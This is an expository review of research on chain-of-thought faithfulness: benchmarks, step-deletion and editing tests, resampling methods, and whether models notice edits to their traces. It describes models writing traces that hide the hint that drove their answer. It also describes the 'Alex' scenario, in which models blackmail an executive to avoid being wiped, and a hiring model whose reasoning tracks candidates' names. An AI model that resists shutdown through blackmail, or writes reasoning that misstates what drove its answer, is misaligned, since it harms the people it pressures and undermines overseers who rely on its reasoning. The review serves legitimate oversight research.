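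Two experts on language-model reasoning labelled every trace as faithful, unfaithful or uncertain. Under their instructions, a trace with factual or logical mistakes still counted as faithful if it truthfully represented the model's reasoning. For each unfaithful trace, they also recorded the reason and the steps at fault. They labelled the traces independently, then discussed every case on which they disagreed or lacked confidence, and used what they found to draw up a list of eight signs of unfaithfulness. The most common sign was skipping a necessary step (24% of unfaithful traces), followed by arguing at length for the chosen option while neglecting the others (20%). In a third round, they checked each other's labels against the list and discarded any case they still could not settle.

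Final agreement was high, with kappas between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the kind of question. But those figures come after two rounds of discussion, so they do not show that two experts reading alone would agree. Young compared three scoring methods and found that results varied even for the simpler judgement of whether a trace acknowledges a hint.

According to the labels, an answer can be right and its trace unfaithful, or the reverse:

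| | Trace labelled faithful | Trace labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The researchers emphasise that the correlation is weak (0.29), but it is not negligible. The experts called 23% of the traces with correct answers unfaithful, compared with 52% of those with wrong answers.

The benchmark then compares automatic detectors with the experts. Some detectors alter the trace, by adding a mistake or deleting steps, and classify it as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. Others use the probabilities that the model assigned along the way. The most successful use a stronger language model to judge the trace. One such judge scored between 42 and 79 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of unfaithful traces a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A language-model judge came first in 15 of the 16 combinations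 of model and question type. Adding mistakes worked fairly well on Llama's algebra traces (an F1 of 67), probably because each step of a calculation depends on the one before.

The judges might do well because the benchmark's published prompt for judging faithfulness uses the same main categories of unfaithfulness as the annotators' guidelines, and a judge sees the same text as the annotators. A high score shows that the model can apply the guidelines much as the experts did. Unless the experts' labels are right, it does not show that the judge detects unfaithfulness.

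*FaithCoT-Bench* also reports that stronger models are harder to check. The same judge had an F1 score of 73 on Qwen's algebra traces and 42 on Gemini's. Some of this gap may arise because F1 tends to fall when fewer traces are unfaithful. Random guessing scored 41 for Qwen and 14 for Gemini. On the misconception questions, however, guessing scored 35 for both models, and the judge's score still fell from 76 for Qwen to 51 for Gemini. The researchers suggest that better models write more convincing misleading traces.

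### A reanalysis of the labels

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (July 2026), Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi examined what detectors were picking up when they agreed with the experts. They started with whether the answer was wrong, a signal that has nothing to do with reasoning. They measured each signal by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen unfaithful trace above a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The wrong-answer signal scored 0.696, higher than any of the purpose-built metrics.

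One of those metrics applies the idea behind comprehensiveness to the steps of a trace. For a trace $C$ with steps $c_1, \dots, c_T$ and final answer $a$, it averages how much the probability of the answer changes when each step is deleted:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl|\,P(a \mid C) - P(a \mid C \setminus c_i)\,\bigr|$$

A high value is supposed to indicate a faithful trace. Angdembay and colleagues tested this signal and others on 633 traces from Llama and Qwen, then separated the correct answers from the wrong ones.

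| Signal of unfaithfulness | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.70 | n/a | n/a |
| Low dependence on steps (as intended) | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| High dependence on steps (reversed) | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Number of steps in the trace | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

On wrong answers, none of the metrics was detectably better than guessing. On correct answers, some had moderate success, but counting the steps did nearly as well as the best of them. Only the judge did better than using whether the answer was wrong as the signal. It also did worse on wrong answers, scoring 0.68 on them and 0.83 on correct ones across the 1,303 labelled traces from all four models. Metrics of this kind therefore give little help in telling whether the reasoning behind a wrong answer is faithful.

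The step-deletion metric tended to give higher faithfulness ratings to the traces that the experts called unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can solve it again when a step is missing, so its answer hardly changes. If the trace was instead built to support a given answer, the model may have no other way to reach that answer once a step is removed. If they are right, the metric measures how strongly the answer causally depends on the text, not whether the text is accurate.

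They found the same reversal in traces they produced by hinting at the right answer to problems the model had got wrong. They kept the traces in which the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. These labels do not depend on annotators, but Llama solved 59% of the problems on another attempt with no hint, so some switches may have been luck. The comparison traces came from problems the model had solved unaided, where deleting a step should matter less anyway. The reversal is therefore good support for the explanation, but weaker evidence that the metric gets faithfulness backwards in general.

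The reanalysis also showed that the benchmark's documentation did not match its data. Each trace has a code from 1 to 4 that combines whether the answer was correct with whether the trace was faithful. The documentation assigned codes 1 and 2 to correct answers and 3 and 4 to wrong ones, but the data used the reverse. For instance, 679 of the 682 traces with code 3 had correct answers. Someone reported the discrepancy publicly on 9 July, and the documentation was correct by 27 July. The labels were unaffected, but anyone who used the documentation to select wrong answers for study would have selected correct ones.

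A less obvious change matters more for how far to trust the labels. The paper reports 185 unfaithful traces with correct answers, but the release that Angdembay and colleagues analysed has 107, even though it contains 120 more traces overall. The experts, or whoever revised the data, must have relabelled or removed at least 78 of them, despite the high final agreement on the labels. As a result, the share of unfaithful traces with wrong answers is 52% in the paper and 69% in the release.

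### Steps that look important and steps that are

A judge might get a whole trace roughly right and still misread how it works. *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, from September 2026, tests whether a reader can pick out the steps that made a difference. Its measure of importance, called advantage, comes from reinforcement learning. Before a given step, the researchers have the model continue the trace 50 times and count how often it reaches its original final answer. They do the same after the step. The advantage of step $a$ at point $s$ in the trace is the difference between the two probabilities:

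$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Here $V$ is the probability before the step and $Q$ is the probability after it. A step counts as consequential if it shifts the probability by more than 10 percentage points, with statistical safeguards against counting shifts due to chance.

One trace for a geometry problem contains two similar-looking steps that both begin "Alternatively, maybe". The first, about whether the model had misunderstood the set-up, had no effect on the probability of the final answer. The later one, about whether it had misplaced point A, uncovered a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%.

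The researchers collected traces from small Qwen models on 180 mathematics problems and asked other Qwen models to rate the importance of each step. Fewer than 2% of the steps in the main test were consequential, so a random ranking would score about 0.02 on their measure of success. Because the reference estimates of importance are noisy, even a perfect judge would score only about 0.5 to 0.6. The best judge without special training scored a ninth of that maximum. Judges trained on the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 where the final answer was wrong, but no more than 0.10 where it was right.

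Angdembay and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with their judge doing better on correct answers. However, the tasks differ. A reader looking for the decisive step in a failed solution can often point to the final answer, because small models sometimes produce a wrong answer abruptly at the end. This doesn't help a reader decide whether the whole trace was honest. In a correct solution, the decisive step may be one of many similar-looking checks, as in the geometry problem.

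Advantage measures only one kind of importance, so someone who disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong. If a model would reach the right answer from any point in the trace, every step has zero advantage, even those the argument needs and a teacher would call essential. Advantage measures how a step changed the model's chances of reaching the right answer, which is closer to what faithfulness requires, but it doesn't show whether the words of the step describe what the model did.

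The researchers gave one small model 100 accounts of personal disputes and asked it who was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its traces contained at least one step that affected the answer. With a hint in the question, only 15% did, because the answer was usually settled before the reasoning began. A reader would miss this, since a trace can mention the hint and pass the test for disclosure even when none of its steps, including the mention, affects the answer.

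All the judges in this study were language models. People might do better, but they would have only the same text, and the researchers suspect that it lacks much of the information about importance in correct solutions.

### Whether readers can label more than coherence

This suspicion leads to a basic objection to expert labels. Readers who see only a question, a trace and an answer can judge whether the trace is coherent, but not whether it accurately describes what the model did.

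*FaithCoT-Bench* concedes that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly. Its best defence is that unfaithful reasoning often leaves visible signs, which can serve as a practical substitute. Another defence is that the labels don't just mark good reasoning, since the annotators were told to ignore errors and labelled 189 traces with wrong answers as faithful. The paper leaves checking the signs against the model's internal processes to future work.

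The reply is reasonable for some signs. If a trace argues for one option and then picks another without explanation, the written argument can't fully explain the choice. A skipped step is more ambiguous. The model may have worked it out without writing it down, in which case the trace fails the strict standard of Barez and colleagues but might pass the looser one of Zaman and Srivastava. Some of the published examples are even less convincing. Asked what "coma" originally stood for, a model reasoned that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, and concluded correctly that it never stood for a phrase. The annotators labelled this unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without explanation, although each step seems to follow from the last. For another trace, the recorded reason is that it "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning", which is a guess about how the model reached its answer.

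The annotators also may not have managed to ignore errors. Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that the annotators could see whether each answer was correct, and a reader who knows an answer is wrong will look harder for faults in the argument. The labelling may therefore explain some of the connection between wrong answers and unfaithful traces.

The reply doesn't help with traces that show no signs of unfaithfulness. In one of the hint experiments, Llama answered E to an algebra problem. When the question included a hint toward B, Llama wrote a tidy derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. Any careful reader would judge that trace faithful, just as they would the explanation that attributed the loan decision to the debt-to-income ratio. When an expert labels a trace "unfaithful", the label is at best a well-founded suspicion, and "faithful" means only that the expert found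 nothing suspicious. A detector that matches these labels perfectly would miss the same unfaithful traces that the experts miss.

Some evidence suggests that the labels capture more than coherence. Angdembay and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell Llama's hint-driven traces from its ordinary ones. They then applied it to expert-labelled traces with wrong answers. It separated unfaithful traces from faithful ones slightly but significantly better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.62. Neither a classifier trained on the text alone nor a probe that saw only the questions could do this. So what the experts noticed may overlap with the unfaithfulness that the hints produced. The same probe failed on Qwen, though another, trained on hints to logic questions, had some success. The researchers also recorded the internal activity while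 the model reread finished traces, so the probe may have detected features of the text that the text classifier missed.

For a more artificial kind of trace, the researchers told the model the right answer and asked for a convincing argument. A probe trained on these traces did not transfer at all in either model. The traces were easy to distinguish from genuine solutions, but the features that distinguished them were not what the experts had labelled. Labels fixed by how a trace was produced may therefore be a poor substitute for expert judgement.

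A more direct check would be to mix hint-driven traces with ordinary ones, hide the hints and correct answers from the experts, and count how many of the hint-driven traces the experts label unfaithful. The traces should come from problems the model repeatedly fails without a hint, so that luck can't explain the change in its answer. Angdembay and colleagues have already identified 47 such traces for Llama and 20 for Qwen.

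## Inserting outside text into a model's reasoning

Researchers often test whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace by altering the trace, usually with text written by a person, a program or another model. The results are easy to misread because the trace may have affected the answer even if the answer stays the same, and a change in the answer doesn't prove that the trace described the model's reasoning accurately.

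### Four tests from 2023

Many of these experiments build on four tests that Lanham and colleagues ran in 2023. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to an assistant with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and collected 100 traces for each question. The traces were short, with an average of four sentences. Here is how each test would alter a trace for the question "What is 5!?", which means 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5:

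| Test | Altered trace | Who writes the new text | Does the model then continue the trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the trace short | "5! = 1x2x3x4x5." | Nobody | No |
| Adding a mistake | "5! = 1x2x3x4x5. 1x2x3x4x5 = 100." | A model without training as an assistant | Yes |
| Paraphrasing | "5! = 1 times 2 times 3 times 4 times 5." | A language model that has not seen the question | Yes |
| Substituting filler | "… … … … …" | A program | No |

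In every test, the model then had to give a final answer.

The first two tests are meant to detect post-hoc reasoning, since neither cutting the trace nor adding mistakes to it should affect an answer that is already settled. Lanham and colleagues scored each set of questions by roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the points at which they altered the trace. Algebra word problems scored 0.44 for cutting and 0.52 for mistakes, while easy school science questions scored 0.02 and 0.07. They took this as a sign that reliance on the trace varies greatly between tasks. The scores for mistakes may be slightly too low, because by their estimate up to a fifth of the "mistaken" sentences did not contain a plausible mistake.

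A trace can also change answers without improving them much. On logic questions from a civil-service examination, writing a trace raised accuracy from 42% to 43%, but these questions scored higher on the two tests than every other task except the algebra problems.

Paraphrasing tests whether the model encodes information in its wording that a human reader would miss. Rewording should destroy any such information and lower accuracy. Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginning of each trace, because the end usually states the answer. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all the tasks, so they concluded that the particular wording was not what made the traces useful.

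Replacing a trace with filler tests whether the trace helps only because it gives the model more computation before it answers. Strings of dots as long as the longest trace did not raise accuracy, and on some tasks they lowered it slightly. Lanham and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone did not explain the benefit.

They also compared models of different sizes by checking how often writing a trace changed the answer. On seven of the eight sets of questions, the trace changed the answer more often for a model with 13 billion parameters than for the one with 175 billion. They described the larger model's reasoning as less faithful, but they had measured only how much the answers depended on the trace. As they acknowledged, they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers, so they could not check the tests against known cases.

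### Two conclusions that newer models have overturned

The result for filler no longer holds in general. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that filler can match a written chain of thought on certain tasks, although the commercial models of the time did not improve with it on common benchmarks. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a later test in which models had to answer fairly easy competition mathematics problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right without filler and 51% with filler such as a list of numbers. So a newer model can use text for computation that the text does not describe. The gain is modest, but part of the benefit of an ordinary trace could also come from such computation.

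In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata made seven kinds of edit, including paraphrasing, to the traces of nine open-weight reasoning models. They used only problems that all nine had solved, so that a wrong answer would probably be due to the edit. They edited each trace at five points, had the model continue it eight times, and counted the model as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer. A separate Qwen model wrote the paraphrases.

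Of the seven edits, paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, even though it preserved the content. This is probably because it removed expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check". About 15% of sentences in ordinary traces expressed doubt, compared with 7% in paraphrased ones, and the models then continued in the same confident style. Paraphrasing also made traces shorter in seven of the nine models. In another experiment, von Recum and colleagues added the single word "Wait" after an unrelated passage near the start of a trace. On logic problems, this raised the models' recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points.

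Wording can therefore matter a great deal even when it contains no hidden code. A paraphrase may lower accuracy simply by removing the model's habitual checks, which are visible to anyone reading the original trace. Lanham and colleagues were unlikely to find this effect because their four-sentence traces left little room for such checks.

### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a variant of the cutting test to 16 models, most of them recent and many of them closed. They asked each model to reason step by step and split its reasoning into sentences. They then deleted one sentence, put the rest into a new prompt along with the question, and asked for the answer. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that lead back to the original answer when the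 model gets only that sentence of the reasoning. The overall score is

$$\text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

so it is high when the model needs most of the sentences and few of them are enough alone. These are some of the results for judging whether reviews are positive and for grade-school mathematics:

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
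|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled (32B) | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "genuine" if it improves accuracy and individual steps matter, "scaffolding" if it improves accuracy but no particular step matters, and "decorative" if neither is true. Their main example of scaffolding is Kimi's reasoning on math problems. Kimi solved 2% of the problems without a trace and 96% with one, but removing a sentence from the trace rarely changed its answer. They conclude that most frontier models produce decorative reasoning, and they attribute the exceptions to reinforcement learning.

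The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. GPT-5.4 can judge a review just by reading it, and the new prompt contains the whole review. Even the sufficiency prompt, which tells the model to rely on a single sentence of reasoning, includes the review, so a sufficiency of 98% may show only that the model can classify reviews.

Traces also repeat themselves. If one sentence says that 3 × 4 = 12, the next that 12 + 5 = 17, and the last that the answer is 17, a model can lose any one of them and still recover the answer. Basu and Chakraborty consider this objection. They argue that if a model has $k$ independent routes to an answer, removing one step can disrupt at most one of them, so that

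$$\text{necessity} \le \frac{1}{k}$$

One argument against redundancy is that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes to judge a review, which is absurd. But the inequality behind this argument makes 1,000 the maximum number of routes, not the minimum. Two routes are enough to bring necessity to zero, because the model can still reach the answer by one when a deletion breaks the other. Redundancy therefore remains a good explanation.

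The scores at the other extreme are doubtful for a different reason. Guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match the original answer about half the time. O4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time when given the whole review, which suggests that many of its replies contained no answer the scoring program could read. A fault in that program had already produced one false result, a necessity of 73% for Claude Opus on news topics, which fell to 3.5% after a correction. The evidence about reinforcement learning is also weaker than it looks, because the two DeepSeek models in the "RL-trained" group are distilled versions, trained on another model's traces.

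Basu and Chakraborty prove that necessity measures the causal effect of the steps only if the model treats the shortened text as a genuine reasoning trace, an assumption they call the key limitation. It is hard to meet here because the text arrives in a new prompt rather than in the model's own reasoning. In a small case study, Hao and colleagues gave models the same hint to leave Abraham Lincoln off a list, either in the user's prompt or in the reasoning trace. Models attributed the omission to the user in the first case and treated it as their own decision in the second.

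### How an answer can survive an edit

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) contains a clear example of redundancy. Small Qwen models, acting as agents, had to decide whether to move a log file based on whether it was locked. Once a model had written its plan, the researchers edited the trace's description of the file. Changing "locked" to "unlocked" never led a model to move it. In one case, the edited list gave alpha.log as unlocked, but the model followed a later conclusion in the trace, which was that alpha.log should be left alone and that a different file was the only unlocked one.

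The edit still made the command to move the file more probable, by about a quarter as much as swapping the whole trace did. Counting only changed actions would have missed this effect of the statement about the file.

Models also repair errors. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia into the reasoning, most models still solved nearly all the problems. A model that rejects a false statement in writing and recalculates has used its trace, but the test for added mistakes counts its unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning.

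Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at such repairs in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers in stages. They then altered a digit in one stage and let the model continue. In the 60 continuations they read, the model openly corrected the error 44 times, carried it through to a wrong answer twice, and reached the right answer without an open correction 14 times. In one of those 14, the problem was 252 + 175 and the altered trace began "252 + 500". The model continued with "− 325" and reached the correct total of 427. That looks like a justification for an answer the model already had. An open correction is harder to interpret, since it could be real checking or another way back to a known answer.

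Other experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest that an edit can change the process it is meant to measure. For 111 + 435, an ordinary trace adds 400 to get 511, then adds 30 to get 541. They changed 511 to 611 at the start of the second sum and checked whether the model would write 641. Across their test problems, the model used the altered number at this stage only 21.1% of the time, which suggests that it mostly ignores its own running total.

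They then repeated the test while controlling the model's attention, or how much it draws on each earlier word. When they forced it to use attention patterns recorded during ordinary, unedited sums, it followed the altered number 73.3% of the time. With patterns recorded during edited sums, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so holding the patterns fixed was not enough to cause the rise. The most natural explanation is that the model normally relies on its running total but draws on other information when the total looks wrong. Forcing a model's attention is also artificial, and the test covered one small model on sums it might manage without a trace. Still, the gap between the two figures shows that researchers who rely on edits alone could badly underestimate how much a model depends on the text they edit.

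An unchanged answer after an edit is weak evidence that the model did not use the trace. The trace may have contained the original statement elsewhere, the model may have corrected the error, or the edit may have made the model ignore a step it would otherwise have used.

### Replacing a sentence with one the model might have written

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) tested whether the source of the inserted text matters. It calls an insertion on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point in the trace. Sentences that a researcher wrote, or that the model wrote in another context, are usually off-policy.

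Macar and colleagues took their main scenario from an earlier experiment at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email for a consulting firm. It learns from the emails that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 p.m., and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. The researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models: two Qwen models, a Nemotron model based on Llama, and DeepSeek R1. They also studied a similar whistleblowing scenario.

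They then inserted sentences that might deter the model, by raising doubts, ethical concerns, consequences or alternatives, or by telling it to pause or question its approach. The sentences came from four sources:

- a researcher, who wrote them by hand
- another model's traces
- the same model's traces from other runs
- resampling, in which the model continued its trace from the chosen point many times and the researchers picked a new sentence with the intended meaning

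After each insertion, the model continued until it reached a decision. Sentences from the first three sources hardly changed how often it chose blackmail or whistleblowing, with effects clustered around zero. Resampled sentences had considerably larger effects, which were more often in a consistent direction. The largest reductions reached 100% for some targets, but this was not typical.

Macar and colleagues also classified the model's immediate reaction, using the 128 characters before and after each insertion:

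| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other run | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

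In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored handwritten sentences more than twice as often as resampled ones. But it changed its plan at almost the same rate, 64.7% and 67.4%. Most of the difference came from cases where the model acknowledged the sentence and carried on as before. The immediate reactions therefore don't explain why the final decisions differed so much.

This may be partly because a new plan isn't necessarily better. In one example, after a handwritten question about whether this was really the right approach, the model stopped thinking about Kyle's passcode and began to consider using his affair to have him removed. This counted as a plan shift. A model can also change course for a sentence or two and then return to its original plan, which a 128-character window would not capture.

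### Why fit matters and authorship does not

A language model calculates the probability of each next word from the text in its context, and nothing in that text records who wrote it. If a researcher inserted exactly the sentence the model would have produced at that point, it would have the same effect as the model's own. "On-policy" therefore describes how well text fits a particular model at a particular point, not where the text came from.

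The blackmail figures support this. The model was about as likely to ignore its own sentences from other runs (27.6%) as handwritten ones (24.5%). The published examples suggest that a sentence fits well when it responds to the specific idea before it. A typical handwritten sentence, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could go almost anywhere. A resampled one, "However, that's speculative", came straight after the model had speculated that Jessica, the woman Kyle was seeing, might have his passcode.

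Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write sentences using the probabilities that the model assigned to words. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones, so choosing likely words was not enough to match their effect. The difference may also arise because resampling can produce a sentence of doubt only at points where the model sometimes writes one, and the model's decision may already be easier to change at those points.

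Von Recum and colleagues tested the effect of authorship differently, by having one model continue another's trace after an edit. Robustness depended far more on which model continued the trace than on which had started it. QwQ-32B, a strong model, was robust on 99.3% of problems when it continued its own traces and on 97.1% when it continued those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model was robust on 65.3% with its own traces and 67.1% with QwQ-32B's.

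In slides from 2026, Macar and colleagues say that off-policy text has a weak effect because it triggers error correction, in which the model disregards a step as "not me" or "not relevant". These are separate explanations. The model might recognise a sentence as foreign, which is a question for other experiments, or the sentence might just have little to do with what the model was working out. The second explanation is enough to account for a vague sentence having no effect.

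One result that limits how far the finding generalises comes from the appendix of *Thought Branches*, which repeats the experiment on mathematics problems. There the model ignored handwritten sentences 9.2% of the time and resampled ones 32.3% of the time, the reverse of the pattern for blackmail. Handwritten sentences also caused more plan shifts (64.7% against 55.1%), although resampled ones had a slightly higher average effect on a five-point scale (3.84 against 3.49). Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections depend less on context in mathematics. For example, "Check that sum again" is useful in nearly any calculation.

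The other is the experiment by Hao and colleagues in which inserted motives kept Einstein and other famous names off most lists. Some of the motives were extremely off-policy, such as avoiding Einstein because "HE IS A HUMAN". Yet for DeepSeek R1, hostile reasons like this worked better than mild ones, such as that pseudoscientists misuse his name. Text that fits the model poorly can therefore still change its output. The insertion named the exact item to leave out, and a list of great scientists has no correct answer to return to, whereas "I'm not sure" leaves the model to work out what should change.

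### Removing an idea that keeps coming back

Deleting a sentence often fails to remove its content, because the model may write much the same thing a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample the trace from the sentence onwards and look for the closest match in the new text. If the match is similar enough, they resample again from there. They define the sentence's resilience as the number of rounds it takes until nothing similar appears.

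They then measure the importance of a sentence $S$ by comparing outcomes with and without its content:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A \mid \text{nothing like } S \text{ from that point on}) \;\|\; p(A \mid S)\,\bigr]$$

Here $A$ is the model's response, classified into one of six categories ranging from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero if they are the same.

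They used this to study sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take as the motive for the blackmail. These sentences were the least resilient in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds, and their importance was close to zero (roughly 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that set out a plan were more important. Inserting sentences about self-preservation also made almost no difference, even when they were resampled. Macar and colleagues suggest that the model writes them as rationalisations after the fact.

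A simpler measure, which allowed the content to reappear later, had given all types of sentence similar importance, so accounting for repetition does help. But the high scores for planning partly result from how the researchers selected the traces for comparison. A plan to threaten Kyle by email is almost part of the blackmail itself, and a trace that never contains anything like it will seldom end in blackmail.

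The result also does not rule out self-preservation as an influence. The emails about the wipe were still in the prompt and could have affected the decision even if the model wrote nothing about survival. Macar and colleagues say that the finding is not definitive, because they did not look inside the models. They showed that the sentences about survival, which look like a confession, did little to cause the decision.

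### Moving a trace from a hinted question to a plain one

Conversely, a trace can change the answer without being an accurate account of it. Zaman and Srivastava's work on hidden hints already gave reason to think so, and *Thought Branches* follows the effect of such hints sentence by sentence. The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek R1 a set of general-knowledge exam questions. The model answered each question 100 times with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer and 100 times without it. On 40 questions, the hint raised the share of answers that matched it by at least 10 percentage points.

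For each of these 40 questions, the researchers picked by hand one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They put the first sentence of that trace at the start of the model's reasoning about the question without the hint, let the model finish 100 times, and recorded its answers. Then they did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end of the trace.

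The more of the trace Macar and colleagues transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, although nothing in its context mentioned a professor. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence at which the answer flipped. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint. They call this "nudged reasoning", in contrast to post-hoc rationalisation. In their view, the model still reasons its way to an answer, but the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider.

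The experiment shows that the text of these traces can lead a model to the hinted answer without the hint. It is less clear how much of that text was due to the hint. The researchers chose traces that ended in a particular wrong answer, and most arguments for an answer make a model more likely to give it. If a model picks the wrong answer 30% of the time without a hint and 45% with one, many of the traces that reach it with the hint might have reached it anyway. A useful comparison would be to transplant traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

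The gradual increase doesn't decide between nudging and rationalisation either, because reasoning written to defend an answer chosen at the start could also build support for it gradually. The drop in uses of "Wait" fits both accounts, since a model that has already settled on an answer would also be less likely to reconsider. A better argument for nudging is that more than 80% of the time, hints of this kind don't change the answer, which would be surprising if the model adopted the professor's answer and argued for it.

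On either account, if altering such a trace changed the model's answer, the test would show that the answer depends on the trace but would not reveal what the trace leaves out.

Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They changed only the name on each of eight CVs, to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and resampled the model's reasoning traces to estimate how much each type of sentence changed the chance of an interview. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised that chance by as much as 7.5 percentage points, while remarks about seniority often lowered it. Some of these sentences were more common for Black women and others for white men, in a pattern that matched the direction of the bias found in earlier research. On average, differences in which sentences appeared statistically accounted for 77.5%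 of the effect of changing the name, though the relationship was significant for only five of the eight CVs. A rejected candidate who read such a trace might learn that the model had thought them too senior, which could have contributed to the decision, but not that the model might have been less likely to mention seniority if they had a different name.

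## Whether models notice reasoning they did not write

Macar and colleagues suggested that off-policy sentences often have little effect because the model disregards them as "not me". This would be another reason why an answer can survive an edit, since even a model that relies heavily on its own reasoning might ignore an inserted mistake that it recognised as someone else's.

### Asking models about edits to their traces

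The most direct test is to edit a model's trace and ask the model whether it was changed. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, knew of only one earlier attempt, an informal study by Cywiński and colleagues (2025). That study found that DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B rarely flagged edits to their traces on mathematics problems, but were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

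Napa and colleagues tested four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The questions came from a graduate-level science test, a broader multiple-choice test (MMLU-Pro) and a mathematics competition. In the detection tests, the researchers edited a random half of the traces, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They warned the models that someone had access to their reasoning and might have changed it. Without this warning, the models did not comment on anything odd, even when the second half of a trace was missing.

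In some runs, the model judged a complete trace. In others, it received the first half of a trace, finished the reasoning itself and then gave its verdict. For single-step edits, the researchers also told the model what kind of edit they had made and asked where it was.

| Edit | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a sentence about the Amazon rainforest | Detect | Better than for other edits, but still often near chance |
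| Insert the same sentence | Locate | 42.5% (GPT-OSS) to 89.5% (Qwen) on MMLU-Pro |
| Delete the second half | Detect | Mostly near chance on the two multiple-choice tests |
| Substitute another model's trace | Detect | Mostly near chance |
| Paraphrase everything so far | Detect | Near chance, sometimes below |
| Delete one step | Locate | Low single digits on MMLU-Pro |
| Paraphrase one step | Locate | Low single digits on MMLU-Pro |

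In the published successes, the models relied on faults that any attentive reader could have found without knowing how Kimi or Qwen normally reasons. Kimi located a deleted step because the trace covered options A to G and then went straight to I. Qwen flagged a substituted trace because the trace attached the wrong letters to the options.

A sentence about the rainforest is easy to spot in a physics problem. When Napa and colleagues instead inserted a sentence that was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the previous step, accuracy fell well below 50%. Missed insertions can't fully explain this, because a model that always answered "no" would still score 50%. The models may also have reported insertions where there were none, or given replies that the scoring program could not read. Faithfulness tests usually insert relevant text, such as a wrong sum, so this harder version is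 a better guide to whether models would notice those insertions than the rainforest sentence is.

The researchers also gave each model traces written by other models, and told it so. On MMLU-Pro, no model was significantly better at detecting edits to its own traces than edits to the others. Napa and colleagues conclude that models have a general ability to spot abnormal reasoning and no special understanding of their own. This comparison could have missed a modest advantage, since with 200 questions in each condition a gap of less than about 10 percentage points would not be significant. The substituted traces are better evidence for the conclusion, because many of them presumably had nothing wrong with them except that another model had written them, and detection was still close to chance.

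### Text that argues against a model's preference

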